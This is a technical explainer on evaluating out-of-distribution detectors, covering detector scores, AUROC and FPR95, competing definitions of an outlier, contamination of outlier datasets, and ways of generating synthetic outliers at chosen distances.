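# Synthetic outliers for testing out-of-distribution detectors, and how their placement changes the scores

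## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how they are tested

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that flags inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. The model is usually a classifier, and the detector is needed when an input belongs to none of its classes. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that receives a photograph of a cat. The classifier computes a number, called a logit, for each type of sign, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Because none of the probability is assigned to "not a sign", the classifier labels the cat as a stop sign or a speed-limit sign, sometimes with a high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*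 (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, and its predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

The detector should catch the cat before anything acts on the label. What happens after a rejection depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions calling for human help, moving to a safe state, or making no prediction. The detector must also let ordinary inputs through, because one that rejects everything is useless even though it catches every cat.

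In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. An outlier, or out-of-distribution (OOD) sample, is an input the detector should flag. Exact definitions of "outlier" differ, but only in cases that are harder to classify than the cat example.

### Six ways to score an input

Each detector reduces an input $x$ to one number, the detector score $f(x)$, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher score means a more outlying input. Many papers use the opposite sign, so the formulas below reverse theirs. In these formulas, $z_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$, and $h(x)$ is the vector of activations in the classifier's last layer before the logits. The space of these vectors is the network's feature space. The first four detectors work on a classifier that has already been trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) calls such detectors "post-hoc".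 Training-based methods instead change how the network learns.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$f_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

A classifier tends to give its top class less probability on an unfamiliar input than on an ID input, and the score relies only on this difference. The 91% for noise is consistent with this, because ID digits usually get more than 91%.

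The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the same logits without normalising them:

$$f_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a scaling constant, often 1. Training pushes up the logit of the correct class, so familiar inputs tend to have large logits and low energy. Softmax discards that overall size. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. Liu and colleagues show a photograph of an ID object and a photograph of a house number whose maximum probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99, but whose energies are −11.19 and −7.11. Some classes get large raw logits regardless of the input, so *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

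Two further detectors measure distance in feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$f_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. The score is a squared distance in units of the classes' own spread, so a small step in a direction in which ID features hardly vary counts as a large one. This treats each class as a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on real features and rejected it. Their own score assumes no shape at all:

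$$f_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert \hat h(x) - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \hat h(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$$

with $\hat h_{(k)}$ the $k$-th closest training vector (they take $k=50$ for a ten-class problem). An input is suspicious if even its nearest neighbours among the training data are far away.

The last two families need no classifier. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input with an encoder $E$ and rebuilds it with a decoder $D$. Its reconstruction error is

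$$f_{\text{rec}}(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

An autoencoder trained only on ID data is expected to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs poorly. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that this can fail completely. A linear autoencoder projects inputs onto a line or plane, so it reconstructs any point already there exactly, however far that point is from the data. For example, if all the ID points lie near the origin on the diagonal of a two-dimensional plot, the point (1000, 1000) has a reconstruction error of zero.

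Finally, a generative model can learn a probability density $p(x)$ over whole inputs, and the negative log-likelihood serves as the score:

$$f_{\text{NLL}}(x) = -\log p(x)$$

Some detectors flag an input as an outlier if a generative model gives it low density. This method can fail because the model may give outliers higher density than the kind of data it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored unseen CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers from SVHN. The average negative log-likelihood, where lower values mean higher density, was 3.464 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for the house numbers.

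### From scores to AUROC and FPR95

A detector needs a threshold, which is usually set using only ID data so that 95% of ID inputs pass. To compare detectors without choosing one threshold, researchers vary the threshold across all values and plot the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted. This plot is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz (2020), in *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*, show that this area is also a probability, which for detectors is the chance that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random ID input. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and a perfect detector reaches 1.

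FPR95 is one point on the curve, the share of outliers the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. A "false positive" here is an outlier that passes as ID, because researchers in this field treat ID as the positive class. This convention is easy to get backwards. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe the false positive rate as the chance of misjudging an ID sample, but their formula computes the share of outliers accepted.

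Suppose five ID inputs have the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five outliers have the scores 3.5, 5, 6, 8 and 9.

| Outlier's score | ID scores below it | Share of ID below | Accepted at threshold 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | yes |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.8 | yes |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.8 | yes |
| 8 | all five | 1.0 | no |
| 9 | all five | 1.0 | no |

The outlier has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs of one outlier and one ID input, so the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. For FPR95, accepting four of the five ID inputs would be only 80%, so the threshold has to rise to 7 to accept all five. Three of the five outliers are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 60%. Changing just the ID score of 7 to 4.5 raises the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 and lowers FPR95 from 60% to 20%.

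The third column of the table averages to 0.84, which is the AUROC again. This holds in general. *A Univariate Bound of Area Under ROC* (2018) writes the area as a count of correctly ordered pairs, divided by the number of pairs. Group those pairs by outlier and the count becomes an average:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F_{\text{ID}}\big(f(o_j)\big)$$

where $o_1,\dots,o_m$ are the test outliers and $F_{\text{ID}}(s)$ is the share of ID inputs that score lower than $s$. An ID input with exactly the same score counts half, as in the formula in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026). In words: **AUROC is the average, over the test outliers, of the share of ID inputs that score lower.**

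AUROC is the average of the outliers' percentiles among the ID scores, each expressed as a number between 0 and 1, so it depends on which outliers are chosen. If half the outliers in a test set are easy, with an AUROC of 0.99 on their own, and half are hard, with an AUROC of 0.60, the combined AUROC is 0.795. Changing the mix can move the result anywhere between 0.60 and 0.99 with no change to the detector. An outlier that already scores above every ID input contributes the maximum of 1, so making it more unusual cannot raise the AUROC.

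FPR95 is the share of outliers that score at or below the 95th percentile of the ID scores. It ignores how far below they fall, so it can disagree with AUROC about which detector is better. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the outliers, Liu and colleagues found that energy cut FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59% relative to MSP, but its AUROC was slightly worse, at 0.910 against 0.919. Energy missed fewer outliers, but by the averaging identity, these figures imply that the ones it missed ranked lower among the ID scores, with an average percentile between 75 and 84, compared with 83 to 89 for MSP.

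Neither metric depends on how common outliers are, although this affects how useful an alarm is. If one input in 1,000 is an outlier, a detector with a perfect FPR95 of zero still flags about 50 ID inputs for every outlier it catches, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

### One dataset in place of everything unknown

Both metrics need a set of outliers, which the standard protocol takes from an existing dataset. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with this practice and with the term "out-of-distribution detection". The best-known pair is CIFAR-10, which contains ten kinds of animal or vehicle, and SVHN, whose images of house numbers are used to represent everything outside those ten classes. A researcher trains a classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, scores the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images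 as ID and the SVHN test images as outliers, and reports AUROC and FPR95.

Sun and colleagues ran four of the detectors above on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, and their results show how much the scores depend on the choice of stand-in outliers. The table gives AUROC with SVHN as the outliers, and then with Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

| Detector | SVHN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
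| MSP | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Energy | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Mahalanobis distance is the best of the four detectors against the house numbers in SVHN and the worst, by a wide margin, against scenes. A researcher who tested only on SVHN would recommend it. Researchers usually respond by averaging over several outlier datasets, which helps, but the average still depends on which datasets they include.

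In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make the more basic objection that most papers aim to catch a classifier's mistakes but test whether the detector can tell two datasets apart. If a classifier that separates apes from bears mislabels an ordinary ape, this test rewards the detector for letting the mistake through, because the ape is in-distribution. When Jaeger and colleagues scored methods by the classifier's actual failures across many kinds of distribution shift, a simple softmax baseline performed best overall. Their objection is fair when the detector is meant to protect a classifier, but it has less force in plain anomaly detection, where the task is to identify outliers.

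### Why researchers generate outliers, and what they do with them

Possible outliers are unlimited, so any collection includes only a small share of them. Yoon and colleagues point out that a detector that recognises cats as outliers may still miss dogs. Even a collection of cat photographs will lack most combinations of eye colour and fur colour. Factors like these vary continuously, so collecting enough photographs to cover them would be expensive.

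The standard pairs also no longer separate good detectors from one another. Yoon and colleagues counted at least seven with near-perfect results on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. By the averaging identity, these detectors score nearly every house number above nearly every ID image, so their results on this pair barely differ. (Older methods can still fail badly on it. In the same comparison, a generative model scored by negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.069 and an autoencoder had 0.080, both far below chance.) Even so, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026), a study of plant-disease images, finds that researchers still evaluate most methods on small, visually uniform benchmarks.

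Many domains have no existing outlier dataset to borrow. Liang and colleagues note that authentic outliers are hard to obtain in practice, and a borrowed set may have ID contamination, meaning that some of its supposed outliers are ID inputs. Generating outliers avoids the search for a dataset. Unlike a borrowed dataset, a generator also has settings that give some control over placement, meaning where the outliers lie relative to the ID data by a stated measure.

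Researchers have tested detectors on synthetic outliers since the protocol was introduced. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 tests of the digit classifier included two kinds of random noise, and MSP reached an AUROC of 0.99 on uniform noise but 0.90 on Gaussian noise. Researchers have since used synthetic outliers in three separate ways.

The first is testing, where the outliers serve only to score a finished detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues built "unit-tests" for this, artificial images that resemble no real photograph but test for specific weaknesses, such as how a detector responds to a camera failure. Many detectors did poorly on them, including some that did well on natural images.

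Some methods use outliers to train the network itself. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier with a penalty on any auxiliary outlier (one used to train or tune a detector) whose energy was below a set margin, and average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 33.01% to 3.32%. Their auxiliary outliers were photographs from the web, as in the related method of outlier exposure. Other methods, such as VOS, synthesise their outliers.

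Tuning uses outliers to choose a setting of the detector without changing the network. Liang and colleagues' score is the gap between the largest logit and the average of the next few. To choose how many logits to average, they create synthetic outliers by blending the features of at most 100 ID images and adding noise, then keep the number that best separates the ID images from the synthetic outliers.

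A test result means little if the detector was tuned on the same outliers, and holding out some of the images is not enough. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines detectors fitted on some images from an outlier dataset and tested on others from the same dataset. Most of the reported gain came from learning what distinguishes that particular dataset from the ID data, and the advantage did not carry over to datasets left out of the fit. The multi-layer version of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector is one of the methods fitted this way, with separate layer weights for each outlier dataset. A generator can also leave a signature on its images, so synthetic outliers used for testing should come from a generator that was not used in tuning.

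## What makes a generated input an outlier

A photograph used as an outlier shows a real subject, which someone has usually labeled. A generated image has no such subject, so the researcher has to decide what would make it an outlier and then check that it is one. The literature offers three main definitions, and many images are outliers under some of them but not others.

### Three definitions

Write $p_{\text{ID}}$ for the probability density of the ID data. Yoon and colleagues define an outlier as an input that the ID distribution cannot produce at all:

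$$x \text{ is an outlier if } p_{\text{ID}}(x) = 0$$

An outlier is any input outside the distribution's support, which is the set of inputs with positive density. This definition needs no threshold, but nobody can apply it directly, because nobody can tell from a finite training set where the density is exactly zero. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so with Gaussian in-distribution data nothing would count as an outlier. Yoon and colleagues choose their outlier datasets using human knowledge of what the pictures show.

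A looser definition asks only that the input be improbable:

$$x \text{ is an outlier if } p_{\text{ID}}(x) < t$$

for some threshold $t$. Mukherjee, Milne and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative*, apply this idea to whole distributions, because a generative model learns a distribution and not single inputs. They compare the log-likelihoods $\log p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ of generated samples with those of ID samples. The generated samples qualify if no quantile of their log-likelihoods is higher than the ID one and the average downward shift is at least a chosen amount $\rho$. Among images of equal likelihood, the mix must stay as it was.

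Suppose half of the ID images have a log-likelihood of −10 and half have −20. A generator that produces the −20 images three-quarters of the time lowers the average from −15 to −17.5, so it qualifies for any $\rho$ up to 2.5. But it produces only images that the ID distribution also produces. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the same is true of any generator that reweights the ID data by likelihood, as theirs aims to do. None of the samples from such generators are outliers under the support definition.

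Bitterwolf and colleagues define an outlier by what the picture shows. If $O(x)$ is the set of classes with an object visible in image $x$, and $\mathcal{C}_{\text{ID}}$ is the set of ID classes, then

$$x \text{ is an outlier if } O(x) \cap \mathcal{C}_{\text{ID}} = \emptyset$$

An image counts as in-distribution (ID) if it contains an ID object, even in the background. A person can check this by looking, so it is the most practical of the three definitions for photographs. It has no obvious counterpart for bank transactions or sensor readings, which leaves only the definitions based on probability for such data.

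The object definition also depends on what a class name covers. In ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one class is labelled both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus", the scientific name of the Bornean species alone. Bitterwolf and colleagues do not accept a Sumatran orangutan as an outlier, because it fits the first name. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a harder case. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and it is then unclear whether a cat is a new class or an unusual member of a known one.

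### A new class or a new appearance

Researchers call the arrival of unseen classes semantic shift. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as in a sketch or a blurred photograph. Covariate shift changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image.

Researchers agree that an image from an unseen class is an outlier, but they disagree about images of known classes whose appearance has changed. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts a blurry dog as ID because it is still a dog, whereas *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats each type of corruption as its own family of outliers. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) cites work on both sides, as well as studies that use their own rules to sort changed images into ID and OOD.

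The argument for rejecting the blurry dog is that classifiers make more mistakes on such images. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, mentions a similar definition, in which an outlier is an input to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes a version in which a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user has chosen. This determines how much blur is too much, but only for a whole set of images and a particular classifier, so the same images could be ID for a better one.

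Whether outliers are defined by class or by appearance affects test scores, because many detectors respond more to appearance than to class. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD, a set of 31,807 photographs from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1k, and matched its style closely to ImageNet-1k. They then tested whether detectors could separate these photographs, as outliers, from sketches of the known classes, as ID. Averaged over 13 networks, AUROC was below chance for all four detectors, at 0.464 for MSP, 0.399 for energy, 0.307 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.263 for nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour detector gave the sketch of a known class the higher outlier score in about 74% of pairs. By the rule in *OpenOOD v1.5*, it ordered those pairs wrongly. If any change of appearance makes an outlier, both pictures in each pair are outliers, so the test can't measure how well a detector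 separates outliers from ID inputs.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the three definitions to five cases.

| Input | Outside the support? | Improbable? | No ID object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy or drawing of a known class, from the ID data | no | often | no |
| Heavily corrupted photo of a known class | unclear | usually | no, while the object is recognisable |
| Unknown animal with a known fruit behind it | unclear | unclear | no |
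| ImageNet photo that shows no ImageNet object | no | not necessarily | yes |
| Mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian | no | no | does not apply |

The toys and drawings come from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet-1k's validation set. Of the 31,448 images with one label, 410 were marked as depictions such as toys and drawings. All ten classifiers tested were less accurate on these than on single-label images overall, by up to 9.8 percentage points. The depictions are rare, but they are still ID data. If a density threshold $t$ lets 95% of ID inputs pass, the other 5% are outliers by definition, so the threshold cannot accept all rare ID images.

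Even a mild change to a photograph can raise its detector scores without changing the object it shows. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, three recent detectors (energy, ViM and ReAct) each gave the photograph a lower score than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD outliers. After the zoom, its score was lower than only 84% of them for energy and about 61% for each of ViM and ReAct. Heavier corruption would eventually make the object unrecognisable, but the object definition gives no exact point at which that happens.

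Bitterwolf and colleagues found a photograph of a flying fox (a large bat) in an existing outlier dataset. There are oranges behind the bat, and "orange" is an ImageNet-1k class, so the object definition counts the photograph as ID even though its source label makes it an outlier. The definition is at its least intuitive here, since most people would say that the picture shows a bat, but it is fair to a classifier that answers "orange".

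In the opposite case, an image lies within the support of the ID distribution but is an outlier by the object definition. Volkov and colleagues found no object from any ImageNet-1k class in 3.8% of the validation images. These images were collected in the same way as the rest, so they evidently lie within the support. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, made a test set from 655 of them. One, labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray, shows a Denison barb, which is an aquarium fish. With a strong classifier, EVA-02, the best of 21 detectors accepted 65.0% of the test images as ID at the 95% threshold.

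The Gaussian mean shows why "improbable" cannot simply mean "low density". The standard Gaussian in $D$ dimensions has density proportional to $e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2/2}$, which is highest at the mean, $x=0$. But $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is a sum of $D$ independent squares that each average 1, so when $D$ is large, nearly every sample lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{D}$ from the mean. For $D = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is about 55, give or take 1 or 2. The density at the mean is then about $e^{1536}$ times the density at a typical sample, so a detector that flags low-density inputs would flag the mean last, even though samples practically never land near it.

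Trained models behave similarly. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) cites a model trained on pictures of clothing that gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but was never seen to generate one. The paper proposes flagging inputs whose log-density is far from the average in either direction. The inputs that pass form the typical set. This test catches the Gaussian mean but misses other strange points. For example, a point with one coordinate at $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ and all the others at zero has an exactly typical log-density, although a coordinate 55 standard deviations from its mean would never occur. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that the typical set is difficult to define usefully beyond simple distributions such as those with independent components.

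Density also depends on how the data are represented. If brightness is uniform between 0 and 1, all values have the same density. Squaring each value to get $y$ changes the density to $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, which is highest for the darkest images. The images are the same, but the bright ones are now the least probable. Anyone who places outliers by probability therefore has to specify the representation as well as the threshold.

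### What ID images in an outlier set do to the scores

The object definition is strict, and existing datasets often don't meet it. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets for ImageNet-1k, leaving out the unclear ones. The table gives the share of ID images they found in five of these sets, and its last two columns give the best scores an ideal detector could reach with that share, as derived below.

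| Outlier set | ID share | AUROC limit | FPR95 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 | 57% |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 | 54% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.79 | 40% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 | 19% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5% |

Some of the contamination is categorical, meaning a whole class in the outlier set overlaps with an ID class. Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet-1k has one for hay. The rest is incidental, as when a photograph filed under "sky" contains a plane. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports that the outlier sets in a standard object detection benchmark also contain ID objects such as dining tables, some of them unlabelled.

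The limits follow from the averaging identity for AUROC. Let $c$ be the share of supposed outliers that are really ID. Suppose that the detector gives every true outlier a higher score than any ID input, and that it scores the hidden ID images like any other ID images. Each true outlier then contributes 1 to the average. A hidden ID image is equally likely to fall above or below another ID image, so it contributes ½ on average:

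$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c)\cdot 1 + c\cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

At the threshold for FPR95, the detector accepts no true outliers and 95% of the hidden ID images:

$$\text{FPR95} = (1-c)\cdot 0 + c\cdot 0.95 = 0.95\,c$$

So on Places, a detector that makes no avoidable mistakes gets an AUROC of 0.70 and appears to miss 57% of the outliers.

For an imperfect detector, Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the general relation. They study a different problem, in which a set of supposed negatives hides some positives, but the mathematics carries over. It can be solved for the true values:

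$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - c/2}{1-c}, \qquad \text{FPR95}_{\text{true}} = \frac{\text{FPR95}_{\text{measured}} - 0.95\,c}{1-c}$$

These formulas hold only if the hidden ID images score like ordinary ones, and on Places they do not. Rozumnyi and colleagues report a best AUROC of 0.946 there with EVA-02, above the supposed limit of 0.70, and the correction would raise it to an impossible 1.60. By the averaging identity, even if every true outlier contributed the full 1, the hidden ID images would have to average at least 0.91, compared with 0.5 for ordinary ID images. The detector exceeds the limit only by scoring most of the hidden ID images as outliers, which is an error under the object definition. It probably does so because the known object is small or in the background of an unfamiliar scene.

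This is also why contamination penalises stronger detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare two classifiers that both use MSP with a threshold of 38%. The stronger one, a Vision Transformer, recognises the oranges behind the flying fox and is confident enough to accept the image, which the benchmark counts as a missed outlier. The weaker one, a ResNet-50, wrongly predicts "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark counts as a correct detection.

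With enough contamination, the order of two detectors can reverse. Suppose detector A wrongly accepts 20% of true outliers and detector B accepts 30%. A is also better at spotting known objects, so it accepts 90% of the hidden ID images and B accepts 80%. With the ID share found in Places, the measured FPR95 is

$$\text{A: } 0.595(0.90) + 0.405(0.20) = 0.617, \qquad \text{B: } 0.595(0.80) + 0.405(0.30) = 0.598$$

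B now looks slightly better, although A is better on both kinds of image. Even when contamination doesn't reverse a ranking, it hides differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from their Species sample, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 points for the stronger Mahalanobis detector. Over 85% of the Species images that a strong detector appeared to miss contained an ID object.

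Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected every image themselves. In the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best detector for EVA-02 has an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO.

### Why the risk grows near the ID data

The risk of contamination rises as outliers get closer to the ID data, however closeness is measured, because a small error in placement is then enough to produce an ID input. Random noise carries little of this risk because it doesn't resemble an ID image, such as a photo of a dog.

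Suppose a generator aims for a distance $d$ beyond the edge of a class in feature space, and its placement error is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of samples that land back inside the class is 2% at $d = 2\sigma$, 16% at $d = \sigma$ and 31% at $d = \sigma/2$. If those samples come out as ordinary pictures of the class, the highest achievable AUROC at these distances is 0.99, 0.92 and 0.85, so even an ideal detector's score falls as $d$ shrinks. Anyone who plots AUROC against distance therefore needs to measure this contamination at each distance, because part of the drop may come from the generator.

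Distance in feature space is also an imperfect predictor of what the picture will show. A text-to-image model turns a numerical code for the prompt into a picture, and some methods make outliers by shifting the code away from a known class. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) warns that the image generator may produce an outlier from a code that counts as in-distribution in the embedding model, and vice versa.

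Choosing prompts by class name can let ID objects into the outlier set. "Police dog" is not an ImageNet-1k class, but German shepherd is, and Bitterwolf and colleagues note that most of ImageNet's "police dog" pictures show German shepherds. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all pictures labelled "aqualung" show a scuba diver, which is also an ID class. An image generator given either prompt would probably produce images of these ID classes too.

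Sometimes the generator fails to produce the object requested in the prompt. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) made auxiliary outliers for training. They used a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into pictures) to paint unusual objects, such as penguins, over the cars and pedestrians in street photographs. In 1,307 cases, the model painted another car over a car. Removing regenerated objects of all classes left 11% fewer outliers than attempts. In a test set with an ID share of 11%, the best possible AUROC would be about 0.945 and the best possible FPR95 about 10%. The formulas should fit better here than on Places, because a regenerated car is an ordinary ID object in its usual setting.

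### Checking that a sample is really an outlier

Human inspection is the usual standard. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours choosing classes for ImageNet-OOD and another 6 removing mislabelled images. But trained people can miss many ID objects in a single pass. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 474 validation images that annotators had marked as belonging to no ImageNet-1k class. They confirmed only 43.2% as outliers and found an ID object in 41.6%. These images were unusually difficult, since all of them had previously been accepted as members of an ImageNet class, so the error rate on typical generated outliers should be lower. The rate may well be similar for outliers deliberately placed close to the ID data.

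The task is difficult partly because annotators must remember 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore displayed a classifier's top five guesses beside each image, and the annotators in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) saw the top 20. Such lists prevent oversights, but they can also bias people towards the model's answer, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge. They don't help when an object is missing from the model's guesses.

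Annotators also drop images they cannot decide on. Rozumnyi and colleagues dropped 980 of their 2,597 candidates for this reason. This keeps the labels clean, but it removes the borderline cases that a test of near outliers is supposed to focus on.

Filtering with a classifier takes less work. The filter discards any generated image that the classifier recognises as ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues object that a filter good enough for difficult outliers would already have to solve the problem being tested. Their results show how badly a weaker filter could distort a test. The best detector in their study accepted 84% of doughnuts and 98% of Galápagos fur seals as ID, mostly mistaking the seals for sea lions. Used as a filter at the same threshold, it would delete most of the doughnuts and nearly all the fur seals, and its own FPR95 on the remaining images would be zero. It would also keep any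 ID object that it failed to recognise. Selecting images that a classifier confidently labels as ID causes trouble too. ImageNet-O was built this way to make it hard, and a fifth of its images in the audit were ID.

Relabelling uses a second model to identify what the picture shows. Ilyas and colleagues used Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a text description. They gave it the names of the requested object and the object it was meant to replace, for example "penguin" and "car". If it labelled the object "car", they restored the original picture. Simpler checks would have missed these failures, because there is an object in the right place and it need not look much like the original car. But with only these two names, relabelling cannot correctly identify a third kind of object, such as a bicycle, if the generator paints one instead.

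The accuracy of relabelling depends heavily on the list of names. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested models that compare an image with written labels, some for ID classes and some for possible outliers. The best FPR95 on their 655 images was about 51% with outlier labels suggested by a language model, and 6.0% with the outliers' correct names. Whoever generates an outlier from a prompt already knows the intended name, so relabelling should work better on synthetic outliers than on collected ones. Suppose a filter mistook 6% of outliers for ID images and 5% of ID images for outliers. If it processed a batch of outliers with 11% ID contamination, less than 1% of the images it kept would be ID. The outliers it lost would again be the ones that most resemble ID images.

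A generated image cannot be traced to a photographer who might know what it shows. Volkov and colleagues settled the species of a snake that ImageNet had mislabelled by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The two species in question look almost identical to non-experts. A generated snake has no species beyond its appearance, so if experts cannot tell from the picture whether it belongs to an ID class, it should be labelled "ambiguous". An outlier set built from close lookalikes will contain many such images.

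Even after automatic checks, people still need to inspect a random sample of the finished set, with a second annotator and several possible class names in mind for each image. If 11% of the set is in-distribution (ID), an audit of 400 images estimates that share to within about 3 percentage points. The researcher can then report the share and give the detector's scores on the ID images hidden among the outliers separately, instead of assuming that these images resemble ordinary ID images.

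## Placing outliers at a chosen distance

The most direct way to control placement is to fix how far the outliers lie from the ID data. This is simplest for tables of numbers, where each row is a point and each column, or attribute, is one of its coordinates. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) catalogues sixteen generators, mostly for such data. The table lists six of them.

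| Generator | Rule | Where the outliers land |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform box | Draw each attribute uniformly between its minimum and maximum, sometimes widened by 10% or 20% | Anywhere in the box, including among the ID data |
| Neighbour balls | Draw from balls around the ID points, with radius equal to the mean distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours | Among the ID data and just around them |
| Gaussian tails | Draw each attribute from outside its mean ± 3 standard deviations | Far out, in the corners |
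| Filtered noise | Add Gaussian noise to a point and keep the result if every ID point is at least $\varepsilon$ away | Beyond a margin of $\varepsilon$, with no upper limit |
| Shifted boundary points | Push points at the edge of the data outwards | Usually just past the edge |
| Shuffled attributes | Draw each attribute independently from its values in the ID data | Within the usual range of every attribute, often in unusual combinations |

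The uniform box is the most common placement, and its results depend heavily on the number of attributes. Suppose the ID data evenly fill a circle that touches all four sides of a square box. The circle covers 79% of the square, so 79% of the supposed outliers are ID contamination. By the formula in the previous section, even an ideal detector then gets an AUROC of only 0.61. In ten dimensions, the equivalent ball fills only 0.25% of its box, so contamination nearly disappears, but the average outlier lies about 1.8 times the ball's radius from the centre, where it is easy to detect. Steinbuss and Böhm also note that such uninteresting outliers soon require a lot of computation in high-dimensional spaces.

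Outliers drawn from Gaussian tails are even easier to detect, because every attribute has to be extreme at once. If the ID data follow a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, ID points lie about 10 from the mean. Steinbuss and Böhm draw the outliers from a Gaussian with its middle cut out, which puts them about 33 from the mean. This generator never produces a record with one impossible value and 99 normal ones, which is a more plausible error.

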